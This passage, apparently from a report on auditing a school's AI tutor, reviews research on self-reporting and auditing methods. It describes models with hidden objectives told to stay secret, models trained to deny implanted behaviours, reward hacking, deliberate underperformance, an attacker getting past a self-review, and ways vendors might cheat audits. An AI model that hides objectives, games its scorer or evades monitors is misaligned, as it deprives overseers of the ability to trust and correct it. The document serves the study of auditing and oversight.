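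The model seems to have cited the instruction to give a smaller number as its explanation because that instruction stands out to anyone reading the prompt. An AI marker could make the same error by citing an obvious spelling mistake when the mark had changed because of a line about the student's disability plan.

The researchers chose this case to illustrate a failure, and such failures are not typical. Six leading models averaged about 0.8 out of 1 on questions of this type, before any adjustment for easy guesses. But a reader can't tell from how an explanation reads whether it is correct.

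Longer reasoning does not reliably help. Blandfort and Pawar found that turning on reasoning left the models' descriptions of themselves largely unchanged. For two of the three more capable models, it improved the predictions they made about themselves from the exact items, but it also improved their predictions about AI agents in general. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, reasoning raised scores for some families of models and lowered them for others.

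Chains of thought can still help an investigator. If an AI marker's raw reasoning contains the words "this student has a plan, so keep it simple", the investigator has good reason to check whether students with plans are treated differently. The absence of such a line is much weaker evidence that they are treated the same, because a model can use a fact without mentioning it.

### Evidence that models have some access

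Some experiments suggest that models can report on what happens inside them. van Duijn and colleagues summarise one in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions. The model predicted these answers more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first model had information the records did not contain.

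Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct method, inserting a pattern associated with a concept, such as writing in capital letters, into a model's activations and then asking whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model described something close to the concept. For capital letters, it reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept", which it could not have inferred from the text of the conversation.

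However, when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that any privileged access models have to their own states is narrow, unreliable and dependent on how the experiment is set up.

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that would fit most of this. When a model is answering a question, its activations contain the information that produces the answer, so training could connect that information to a report. How often the model gives away answers across thousands of conversations is not present in its activations at any one moment, because it follows only from how the weights respond to each conversation. If this is right, a model might learn to report on its current answer and still be a poor source on its general habits. The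 researchers present this as their interpretation, and nobody has yet shown that it is correct.

A model's confidence in its answers is the most practical example. In a 2022 study, models estimated fairly accurately whether they knew the answer to a question. Later work found that this accuracy varies between tasks and models, and that models are mostly overconfident when they state their confidence in words. A student can still usefully ask "How sure are you, and which step is most likely to be wrong?" and then check that step. If she insists on a different answer, the model may abandon a correct one, as models did in the sycophancy test.

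### What to do with the answers

| Question | What the reply can offer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model are you? | A clue, unless the vendor has given the tutor another identity | The vendor's record of versions |
| What are your instructions? | Sometimes the real text, sometimes an invention | The system prompt itself |
| Is anyone storing or reading this? | Nothing beyond what the vendor wrote in the prompt | The logs, alert settings and contract |
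| Why did you give that answer? | Ideas about what to test, and feedback the student can judge for herself | The same work with one fact changed |
| What would you do in another situation? | Very little, and probably too favourable | Tests on realistic cases, or results from similar models |

A system's reports about itself are most useful to a school when someone can check them. Suppose a student asks the tutor why its explanations are so short, and it replies that it was instructed to keep things simple for students with a disability plan. The vendor might say, perhaps correctly, that the model made this up. Under the contract terms described earlier, the district could check both the system prompt and the tutor's behaviour. If the prompt contained no such instruction but the tutor did give shorter explanations to students with a plan, its reply would have been false about its instructions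 but would still have led the district to a real fault.

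## Training systems to report on themselves

Models describe themselves poorly without training for it, so several research groups have tried to train them to do it better. A model can withhold something it could have reported, or a learned habit can affect its replies without appearing in its descriptions of itself. Some of the new methods train models to be candid, and others try to teach them to describe their learned habits.

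Suppose the tutor's vendor fine-tunes (further trains) the developer's model on 5,000 comments teachers wrote on students' essays. If those teachers criticised students with disability plans less, the model may learn to do the same. This habit would not appear in the system prompt, and the district would find it only by testing for it. An auditor could use a good self-report from the model to decide what to test.

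### Learning to admit mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 very short conversations. In each one, the model answered a school-level factual question, sometimes wrongly, and the user then asked whether the answer was true. The model learned to reply honestly. The researchers call this method self-report fine-tuning.

They then tested whether honesty about facts carried over to a quite different situation, in which the model had an ordinary job but its system prompt also contained a hidden objective and instructions to keep it secret. In two of the four tasks, the model was an AI tutor helping someone learn a new topic. One tutor had to obtain the user's email address, and the other had to send the user a suspicious link.

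When the researchers asked about hidden objectives afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it, and it falsely claimed one in at most 1 percent of the cases where none existed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original. When questioned further, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

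The fine-tuned model still pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before. It also became less likely to follow a system instruction that conflicted with a user's request, doing so 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. A tutor with that fault would probably give in more often to a student who demands the answer. Li and colleagues also tried leaving the original model unchanged and using the fine-tuned copy only to answer questions about the original's transcripts. This still worked better than questioning the original, but the copy was more easily misled by a decoy, an innocent objective that the researchers supplied as a cover story.

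The honesty largely failed to carry over when the model learned to admit only wrong answers that someone else had written for it. It also mostly disappeared when the admissions were accurate but contradicted what the model apparently believed. So the method seems to teach a model to report what it believes, which would not help with a fault the model has not detected.

The bigger problem for a school is that all the hidden objectives were in the system prompt, so a district with the right to read the prompt could find them faster that way. Li and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for objectives a model acquires in training, and the habit learned from the teachers' comments would be one of those.

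### Confessions after an answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model that writes a second output on request after it has answered. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, reports whether the answer followed each, and notes any doubts. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation never lowers the answer's score.

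In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, and then stated in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4 percent. The wording suggests that this is a share of all the tests rather than of the violations. If so, and if the model had broken instructions in 20 percent of the tests, it would have failed to confess to about 22 percent of its violations.

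*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model trained to confess should learn to do so honestly. If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50 percent chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, cheating earns more reward. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how it did so. As long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, confessing earns more than trying to fool the judge again. An experiment with the word-count task supports this. The model got better at fooling a judge that counted badly, but by the end of training it confessed to nearly all its failures.

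The same researchers compared confessions before and after training. Where the model had misbehaved, training mostly replaced expressions of uncertainty with plain admissions. That is useful, but a model that says it is unsure isn't hiding much, so training may have improved thoroughness as much as honesty. The trained model did worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of these cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say they were deliberate.

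A vendor could request a confession after each of the tutor's replies and log it. This might well catch a tutor that gave away an answer against its instructions, but it looks less promising for the disability question. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, and a model that writes gentler comments for a student with a plan may not register this as breaking any rule. Barak and colleagues also tried confessions on tests of whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which is close to what the district wants to know. In many of those tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain of thought.

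### One adapter for many models

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that somebody can attach to a model and later remove. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used one to make fine-tuned models describe what they had learned:

1. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, giving each a known behaviour. One copy added errors when a user asked it to fix spelling, and another played down fire risks.
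2. They trained a single adapter on all these copies together, so that any copy with the adapter attached would describe its own behaviour.
3. They trained the adapter further to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.
4. They attached it to models it had never encountered and asked general questions about unusual behaviour.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours and to deny them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool. The lead is modest, and the scoring was generous because the investigator made ten guesses about each model and needed only one to be right.

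Another test model had learned dozens of habits that all served one hidden goal, pleasing the system that scored its replies. The model described 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the goal. A real AI tutor also has many habits, so an auditor should expect a partial list.

The adapter also works best on behaviours added by fine-tuning. In tests of two behaviours, 22 and 26 percent of answers reported the behaviour when the researchers added it after training the adapter, compared with 8 and 10 percent when it had been in the base model all along. If the tutor's uneven feedback came from the developer's original model rather than the teachers' comments, the adapter would be less likely to reveal it.

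Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false reports. The adapter often makes a model report one of the behaviours used in training when the model has none of them.

*WaXup* (2026) builds on the idea by testing a related adapter on AuditBench models. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) also builds on it, asking a model for a "self-audit report" that compares its behaviour on a named subject with the base model's. Naming the subject would suit a school, which already knows it wants to ask about students with disabilities.

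### A reviewer that switches on afterwards

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) puts an "honest persona" into an adapter that stays off while the model answers. The adapter then switches on, reviews the answer and gives it a pass or a fail. Because the adapter is off while a tutoring model writes to a student, it can't make the tutor less obedient, as fine-tuning the model to report on itself might.

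The training examples came from pairs of prompts, one neutral and one that nudged the model towards a fault such as flattery. Another AI model wrote the reviews and was told which prompt had produced each answer. The persona therefore learned from reviews containing information that an outsider could not get from the answer alone.

Dietz and colleagues tested the method on a model that secretly tailored its answers to its scoring system. The model had learned fictional beliefs about what the system rewarded, such as giving countries' populations in brackets. Before the training, it never reported exploiting these beliefs. Afterwards, the persona failed 96.6 percent of the answers that exploited them and passed 95.3 percent of those that did not. An ordinary model given the same answers caught 46.1 percent of the exploiting ones. This comparison is not quite fair, because the ordinary model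 had no training as a reviewer. The persona's reviews are better evidence of inside knowledge, since they often identified the particular fictional belief.

Half of the answers in this test were bad, and a school would hope for far fewer. If 10 of a tutor's 1,000 replies had the fault, the persona, at the same accuracy, would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 47 good replies. Roughly five in six of its warnings would then be false. Staff could still use the warnings to decide which replies to read.

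The persona was very bad at spotting made-up statistics unless it had been trained on them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. A tutor that invents a fact about the French Revolution might therefore pass its own review. An AI attacker that targeted the review got past it after about four attempts on average. Adding one sentence to the review instructions stopped the attacks on one model, but similar changes made no difference on another.

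### An adapter made for the model under audit

An introspection adapter may fail on a model unlike those it was trained on. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) therefore train a new adapter for each model they audit. This Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR) requires both the model and its fine-tuning data.

They first look for a trace of what the model learned in fine-tuning. They run up to 500 of its fine-tuning examples and an equal number of ordinary prompts through the model, and record the activations just before each reply begins. The average difference between the two sets of activations is called the "behaviour direction". For the example tutor, it might reflect how the model prepares to comment on an essay.

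The adapter then learns to complete openings such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that", with a training objective that has three parts:

- **Language.** The adapter learns to continue these openings in ordinary English, so that the model neither refuses nor slips into another language.
- **Alignment.** The training pushes the model's activations towards the behaviour direction while it writes about itself. Without this, it tends to fall back on stock claims about being helpful and harmless.
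- **Stability.** The training penalises activations that drift from describing a behaviour towards acting it out. A model that has learned to answer in French should say so in English, not start speaking French.

The researchers tested the method on a model that switched to French after a trigger code, removing each part of the method in turn. The full method produced clear reports in 16.6 percent of answers, compared with 4.8 percent without the alignment part and 5.2 percent without the stability part. Without the language part, there were no clear reports, and 498 of 500 answers were in French.

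They then compared SAR with the introspection adapter on eight versions of one model, seven with an implanted behaviour and one control. Each version answered each of 100 general questions about itself five times. A question counted as a hit if any of its five answers described the behaviour.

| What the model had learned | Introspection adapter's hit rate | Which adapter did better |
|---|---|---|
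| To answer in French after a trigger code | 0.00 | SAR |
| To insert French phrases after a French cue | 1.00 | Introspection adapter |
| To format replies like a computer terminal after a personal aside | 1.00 | Introspection adapter |
| To phrase word-counting answers as requests for cooperation | Near 0 | SAR |
| To answer trivia falsely, which spread to other questions | 0.08 | SAR |
| To put poison in fish recipes, which spread to other dangerous advice | 0.37 | SAR |
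| To name former German cities, which spread to talk of German nationalism | 0.33 | Introspection adapter |
| Nothing hidden, only more thorough answers (control) | 0.36 | SAR |

SAR averaged 0.66 and stayed above 0.10 throughout, while the introspection adapter averaged 0.39. An auditor could hardly have predicted where the adapter would work, since it scored 1.00 on one French behaviour and 0.00 on the other. Changing only the technical settings for fine-tuning cut the adapter's score for inserted French phrases from 1.00 to 0.10.

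The introspection adapter failed completely on the switch to French and the requests for cooperation, where at least 99 percent of its answers confidently described some other behaviour that the model did not have. Across all eight versions, such false reports made up 59 percent of its answers and 29 percent of SAR's. An AI judge produced these figures. Independent raters found a smaller difference, with the introspection adapter giving 1.3 to 1.7 times as many false reports as SAR.

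SAR's hit rates also make it look more reliable than it is, because a question counts as a hit even if only one of its five answers is correct. The main results come from the best saved version of each adapter, and an auditor who doesn't know the behaviour may not know which version is best. In a repeat run that stopped at a fixed point, clear reports about switching to French appeared for 53 percent of questions, compared with 89 percent in the main run.

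An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can read it, so SAR is useful to them only if it reveals more than the data do, which it sometimes did. One model was fine-tuned only on false trivia answers, but with SAR attached it often correctly said that it tended to say untrue things in general. The AI judge counted 420 of 500 answers as broad reports like this, though raters who checked a sample from the three behaviours that had spread beyond the training data agreed with only about 30 percent of such labels. SAR also rarely reported the switch to French before the model had learned it, but did so much more often afterwards, even though the training data were the same. This suggests that the reports reflect the model and not just its data.

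For the district, SAR's most serious limitation is that it identifies the behaviour but not what triggers it. Kutsyk and Zieliński scored only the behaviour, and found that correct reports from both adapters often included an invented trigger. A report on the tutor might correctly include "I give gentler criticism" but wrongly give the essay's length as the trigger. The district needs to know the actual trigger to tell whether the tutor treats students with disability plans differently.

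### From implanted behaviours to a real tutor

In nearly all these experiments, researchers had planted the behaviour and could check each report against it. An auditor of the tutor cannot do this, because she does not know beforehand how it behaves. She might get three equally confident reports, of which perhaps only one is true: that the tutor criticises students with disability plans less, that it praises long essays, and that it recommends one brand of calculator.

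Li and colleagues suggest treating details that recur in most interrogations of a model as true, but this rule fails if the model keeps repeating the same invention. The auditor needs a check that does not depend on the model's reports, such as submitting the same essays with the plan status switched. If she is using an introspection adapter, she could also attach it to the base model without the vendor's fine-tuning. If the same claim about the calculators appears, the vendor's data probably didn't cause it, and it may be an invention left over from the adapter's training.

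A report of no fault would prove even less. Most of the planted behaviours are distinct and easy to describe in a sentence, whereas the tutor's fault might be a small difference in average tone across thousands of comments. Nobody has shown that these methods can detect such a subtle difference. Even on AuditBench, the investigator with the introspection adapter missed the behaviour 41 percent of the time.

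Whoever trains a system to report on itself can also influence what it reports. Researchers trained the AuditBench models to deny their behaviours, and a vendor could do the same with an AI tutor, or just reward the reports it likes. An outside auditor should therefore train or choose the adapter.

### Who could run these methods

| Method | What it needs | Who could use it on the tutor |
|---|---|---|
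| Self-report fine-tuning | Permission to fine-tune the model, which some developers sell as an online service | The developer, or the vendor if the developer offers that service |
| Confessions | Control over the model's training, then a standard request after each answer | The developer for the training, and the vendor for the requests if the developer supplies such a model |
| Introspection adapter | The weights, and an adapter trained on many copies of the same base model | The developer, or an auditor with the weights |
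| Split personality training | The weights, and thousands of example reviews | The developer, or an auditor with the weights |
| SAR | The weights, the activations and the fine-tuning data | The developer, or an auditor with the weights and the data |

The district could not run any of these methods itself. The vendor couldn't run the three adapter methods either, because it can only use the developer's model over the internet. A vendor that built its tutor on an openly available model would have the weights and its own fine-tuning data. It could also start with less work by using the adapters that Shenoy and colleagues have released, though each fits only models derived from the same base.

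An auditor needs no technical access to use a trained SAR adapter, because they type questions and read the answers. A vendor could therefore give the district a test account with the adapter attached. It would be even more useful for the vendor to list every behaviour the adapter reported, with the test that confirmed or ruled out each one. The district's audit clause already entitles its auditor to the vendor's internal test results, which could include this list.

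## How much access an audit needs

Several of the self-report methods require the model's weights, which an auditor may never get, but the district can run other tests using only student test accounts. It needs to know which questions it can answer with those accounts before it negotiates for more access.

### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. When they wrote in 2024, most publicly known outside audits of the most capable AI systems had been of this kind. They worried that the practice would become the norm, and that weak audits would give regulators false confidence. Some companies would have welcomed that norm. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as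 testing its inputs and outputs.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for a living, read the paper hoping to learn what she could do with more access, but she was not impressed. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe, she responds to the five limitations of black-box audits that the paper lists.

The paper first argues that an AI system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, for example, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess, but uses all the historical data she can get, either from the company or through a regulator that insists on it, to see how the system treated real people. For the tutor, that would mean the log of every message and alert. Invented messages could not match this log as evidence about false alarms. But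 old logs can't show how next month's version will behave, and nobody has marked the disclosures that the tutor missed.

O'Neil's kind of audit also needs more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, because it relies on records of real use, which auditors must get from whoever holds them. A district with only test accounts could not carry it out. Both sides want auditors to have information that an ordinary user lacks, so they disagree less than the titles suggest.

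With black-box access, an auditor also can't study the parts of a system separately. O'Neil agrees but says this is not a flaw, because an audit should establish whether something is going wrong and leave finding the cause to the people who repair it. Such an audit is enough for a district deciding whether to suspend the tutor. But if the vendor blames the developer's model and the developer blames the vendor's prompt, the district won't know whom to press for a repair.

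Casper and colleagues disagree most sharply with O'Neil about misleading test results. They argue that a system can pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers without fixing the bias. O'Neil doesn't care what the reasoning looks like as long as the system passes consistently, preferably on many tests. One reader of her blog worried that this could become a box-checking exercise. She answered that every system needs constant monitoring anyway, because "things change in weird ways".

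Monitoring would catch a tutor that gets worse, but it works less well against a company that prepares for the test. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. O'Neil's use of historical records helps because a vendor can't prepare for a test that consists of last year's conversations, though the vendor could still leave some conversations out of the export.

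Both sides agree that black-box explanation methods, which change part of an input and observe what happens to the output, often fail to identify the real cause. O'Neil concludes that auditors should stop trying to understand how an algorithm reaches its decisions and instead test whether it harms people. The mother of the flagged student didn't need to know how the model reached its decision either. She needed the alert threshold and the date the vendor changed it, both of which are in the vendor's records.

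Last, the paper argues that black-box findings give little help with repairs. A developer can train the model on the examples it failed, but this may not fix the cause. O'Neil answers that an auditor who is also paid to fix problems has a conflict of interest, because she has a reason to find problems, or to find only the ones she can fix. O'Neil is right to keep the two jobs apart, but an auditor can still save the engineers time by reporting which component failed, without being paid for the repair.

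O'Neil's approach suits a system that makes thousands of similar decisions and records each one, such as a system that marks exams or issues alerts. It is less suited to finding faults that are very rare or that someone is trying to hide.

### What deeper access adds

An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the system fail. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found by searching this way on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed ones. Some of these inputs look like gibberish, and a human tester would almost certainly never have typed them. A student wouldn't type one by accident either, but could find one online and share it with classmates.

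White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. If it doesn't, querying it can show this only for the cases she tries. With access to the activations, she can train a simple classifier to detect whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier can't, the model is unlikely to be acting on those views. This would work less well for the tutor, because if the vendor's code puts a student's disability plan into the prompt, the activations will almost certainly contain it. The auditor would still have to find out whether the model uses it.

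An auditor can use a vendor's documents to decide where to look and to avoid repeating tests the vendor has already run. Cen and Alur describe a case in which reading the design might have exposed a problem early. Around 2017, Facebook began to weight emoji reactions five times as heavily as "likes" when ranking posts in its news feed. This promoted emotional content, and its data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021.

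Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit. The same training data can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who has read every design document still doesn't know how the finished product behaves. Testing the product shows this directly, and the test still works after the company changes the model. That is useful to a district whose vendor might switch models during the school year. Cen and Alur would add more access when the audit question requires it, such as whether the developers followed good practice or what they intended.

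Companies resist deeper access mainly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. In one version, the auditor writes her analysis using a mock model and mock data, and the company then runs it on the real ones. The tutor's vendor could do the same with its logs. An auditor would develop the comparison of false alarms on invented messages and receive only the totals from the real ones.

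These arrangements are not perfectly safe, because certain combinations of weights and activations could allow someone to reconstruct the model. Somebody would therefore have to settle disputes over what an auditor may request. If an interface is too restrictive, auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities on similar terms.

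### Trading access for queries and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and colleagues published experiments on how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or computing power.

They replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They then varied three things:

- **Access.** At the lowest level, the probe received only the audited model's answer. At higher levels it also received the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.
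- **Queries.** The probe had more or fewer of the model's responses to learn from.
- **Computing power.** The probe itself was larger or smaller.

For each combination of access and number of queries, the researchers trained the probe and measured its performance on new cases. They then drew curves connecting the combinations that performed equally well. These curves show how many additional queries could make up for an auditor having less access.

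The method only works where researchers already know the right answers, so an auditor couldn't run it on a real product. But she can use its results to decide in advance what to ask for.

**Measuring a fairness gap.** The probe had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, which can range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, with gaps of various sizes. Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small benefit of deeper access makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and it supports O'Neil's view for audits that compare groups.

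**Detecting altered answers.** Here the company cheats by answering the auditor's query about one case with the model's answer to a different one. In the tutor's case, a vendor might receive an essay from a student with a disability plan and return the model's comments on a similar essay from a student without one. The researchers trained 1,500 small models for this task. For each query, they substituted a similar one that the model answered with similar confidence but in the opposite way.

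The probe was scored by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen altered answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

When the probe had only the model's predictions, it scored about 0.5, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A yes or no alone doesn't indicate which case it belongs to. The numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retains details of the original case that later layers lose. Queries beyond about 100 per model made little difference.

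A vendor willing to cheat is a serious problem for black-box audits, because it can answer an auditor's query with the system's output for a different input. An AI tutor's written comments would give the auditor more evidence than a yes or no, since comments on the wrong essay might mention things the student never wrote. But a vendor that knew about the test could choose its substitutes carefully. Access to the system's internal data helps only if the vendor doesn't fake that data too, though faking it consistently across many layers and queries is harder.

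The last task was to detect lies by four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and a hidden system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

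Giving the probe access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised its AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without access to any hidden layers, the probe averaged 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. With access to one layer, it reached 0.92 after training on only 100 conversations and 0.98 after training on 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

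An auditor could therefore ask for much less than full access and lose little, though how much she needs depends on the model. Using only the text of replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. Mistral was the only model where access to deeper layers kept improving the score.

The detectors were much worse at recognising new kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing something or changed their usual answer when a user had stated a harmful purpose, and on models that claimed the opposite of how they had described themselves. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed answers, the detectors for two of the models scored slightly below 0.5. More training data generally made these results a little worse, and more access did the same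 for some kinds of lie. The researchers suspect that the detectors had learned features of one kind of lie, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

A vendor that advertises a lie detector with a score of 0.99 should have to say which lies it was tested on. Even a perfect lie detector would not catch honest mistakes, such as an AI tutor calling a logged conversation private because it has no information about the logs.

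The experiments are limited because the models in the first two tasks take only five inputs and the lies come from a benchmark rather than real use. The highest level of access they test is to a model's hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues did not test what an auditor gains from documents, logs or training data, so their results don't show how useful the vendor's system prompt would be to the district.

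### A hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams with different levels of access to a language model looked for its hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only query the model over the internet did not.

The game is good evidence that an auditor limited to queries can miss something important. It is weaker evidence for white-box access in particular, because the successful team had both the training data and the weights, and either might have been enough. Another study that Goyal and colleagues cite found that deception detectors that used a model's internals were only slightly better than detectors that didn't.

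An auditor with the vendor's files could read the teachers' comments used to fine-tune the tutor, even without the developer's weights.

### What test accounts can detect

Queries work well for measuring differences between groups, as the fairness experiment suggests, but the auditor has to send enough of them. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, the standard statistical method for deciding whether evidence is strong enough to reject an assumption. They compare the assumption to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it.

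If the district presumes that the tutor sends alerts equally often for both groups, the vendor will usually pass a small, careless test. If the contract instead presumes a difference until the vendor shows it is less than two percentage points, the vendor has a reason to pay for a large test.

Suppose an auditor writes harmless messages that could look worrying, such as questions about a sad novel. If 12 percent of them set off an alert from accounts with a disability plan and 8 percent from accounts without one, how many must she send to detect the difference? She accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting one of this size. The usual approximation is:

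n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.12 − 0.08)² ≈ 880

Here n is the number of messages for each group, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the two risks she chose. She needs about 1,760 messages in all, which a program could send in an afternoon if the contract permits automated queries. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more messages. To distinguish 11 percent from 9 percent, she would need about 3,500 for each group.

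An auditor can save effort by sending each message from both kinds of account. Suppose 6 percent of messages set off an alert from both accounts, 6 percent only from the account with a plan, and 2 percent only from the one without. The overall alert rates are then 12 percent with a plan and 8 percent without, and about 390 pairs of messages would be enough to detect the difference.

The paired test shows only whether the tutor reacts to the plan itself. If some students with plans write in a way that the alert system misreads, both accounts will trigger the same false alarm and the test will find no difference. To detect that, the auditor needs real student messages, as O'Neil recommends. Alerts would probably be much rarer in ordinary use. If the rates were 1.2 and 0.8 percent, she would need about 9,700 messages from each group, and more if a few talkative students wrote most of them. A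 small district may not have that many from students with plans, which is another reason for districts to audit a shared product together.

Rare faults are harder to find with queries. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains an unusual character that makes the tutor print the full answer to a homework problem. Each random prompt has a 99.99 percent chance of missing the fault, so the chance that 3,000 random prompts all miss it is 0.9999^3,000, or about 74 percent. A 95 percent chance of finding it would take about 30,000 prompts.

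Even a fault this rare matters. If the district's students send 100,000 messages a month, about ten of those messages will trigger it, and a student who notices will probably tell friends. A programmer who reads the code that handles unusual characters might find the fault in an hour. If the fault is in the model rather than the code, the auditor would need the weights to search for it, and might still not find it.

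### Access to the model and access to the product

An auditor with all of the developer's model weights would still have access to only part of the tutor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* illustrates the risk of reviewing only part of a system with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted with the rest of the aircraft, and pilots lacked training to counter the software's errors.

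The review looks at 58 documents about audits that examine such connections in AI systems. It distinguishes connections among the parts of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between one AI system and another. The tutor could fail at any of them:

- The vendor's code shortens long messages before it scores them. A student describes abuse in her last sentence, and the part of the product that assigns the risk score never receives it.
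- The tutor sends the alert correctly at eleven on a Friday night, and nobody at the school opens it until Monday.
- The vendor's product asks the developer's model to label each message "high" or "low". After an update the model writes "high risk" instead, and the vendor's code ignores a label that it doesn't recognise.

The developer's model could pass a thorough white-box audit in all three cases. An auditor with a test account and access to the staff inbox would have a fair chance of noticing the first and third, although she might need the vendor's code to explain them. She would have to ask the school about the second.

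Nearly 75 percent of the audits in the review take an internal approach, and only about a quarter discuss the involvement of outside vendors. The review suggests that limited access is part of the reason. One team auditing the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only a single product because it could not get access to others. The drug company AstraZeneca relied on outside suppliers for data and models, which limited what it and its auditors could examine in an ethics audit. Developers rarely worked with the companies that build on their models to trace a problem from one to the other.

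These figures describe what people have written about auditing more than what auditors do. Almost two thirds of the documents propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5 percent refer to an established standard or certification. The researchers searched mostly academic databases, in November 2024, so they will have missed many commercial audits and everything more recent. Fewer than 30 percent of the documents deal with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal AI. Still, very few of the documents discuss vendors, even though the review selected them because they looked beyond the model.

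Outsiders can get fuller access in other industries. The review cites an international programme for medical devices in which the participating regulators have full access to the systems they audit, even though device makers also have trade secrets.

Inspecting the whole product once is not enough either. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users change their behaviour in response to a system, so tests before release can't anticipate everything. Students might learn that a certain word brings a counsellor to the classroom and start using other words. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to keep estimating the risk that a system breaks a stated limit while people are using it. The district could repeat its comparison of the tutor's false alarms each term.

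### The least access for each question

A district with limited bargaining power should ask only for the access its questions require. Most questions about the tutor can be answered with test accounts and the vendor's records, and only a few require access to the internals of the developer's model. The pairings of questions and access below assume that the vendor's records are genuine and that the auditor is testing the version students use. Both assumptions need separate proof.

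| Audit question | Least access likely to be enough | Why less would not do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feedback change when only the plan status changes? | Black-box access, with test accounts that allow the switch and accept automated queries | An ordinary student can't change her own status |
| Does the tutor send alerts for common kinds of disclosure? | Black-box access and the staff inbox | The reply to the student may not show whether an alert went out |
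| In real use, do students with plans get more false alarms? | The vendor's logs, the district's list of plans and staff follow-up notes | Invented messages may not resemble what these students write |
| Does a rare input make the product fail? | Source code and filter settings, plus the weights if the fault may lie in the model | Thousands of random queries would probably miss it |
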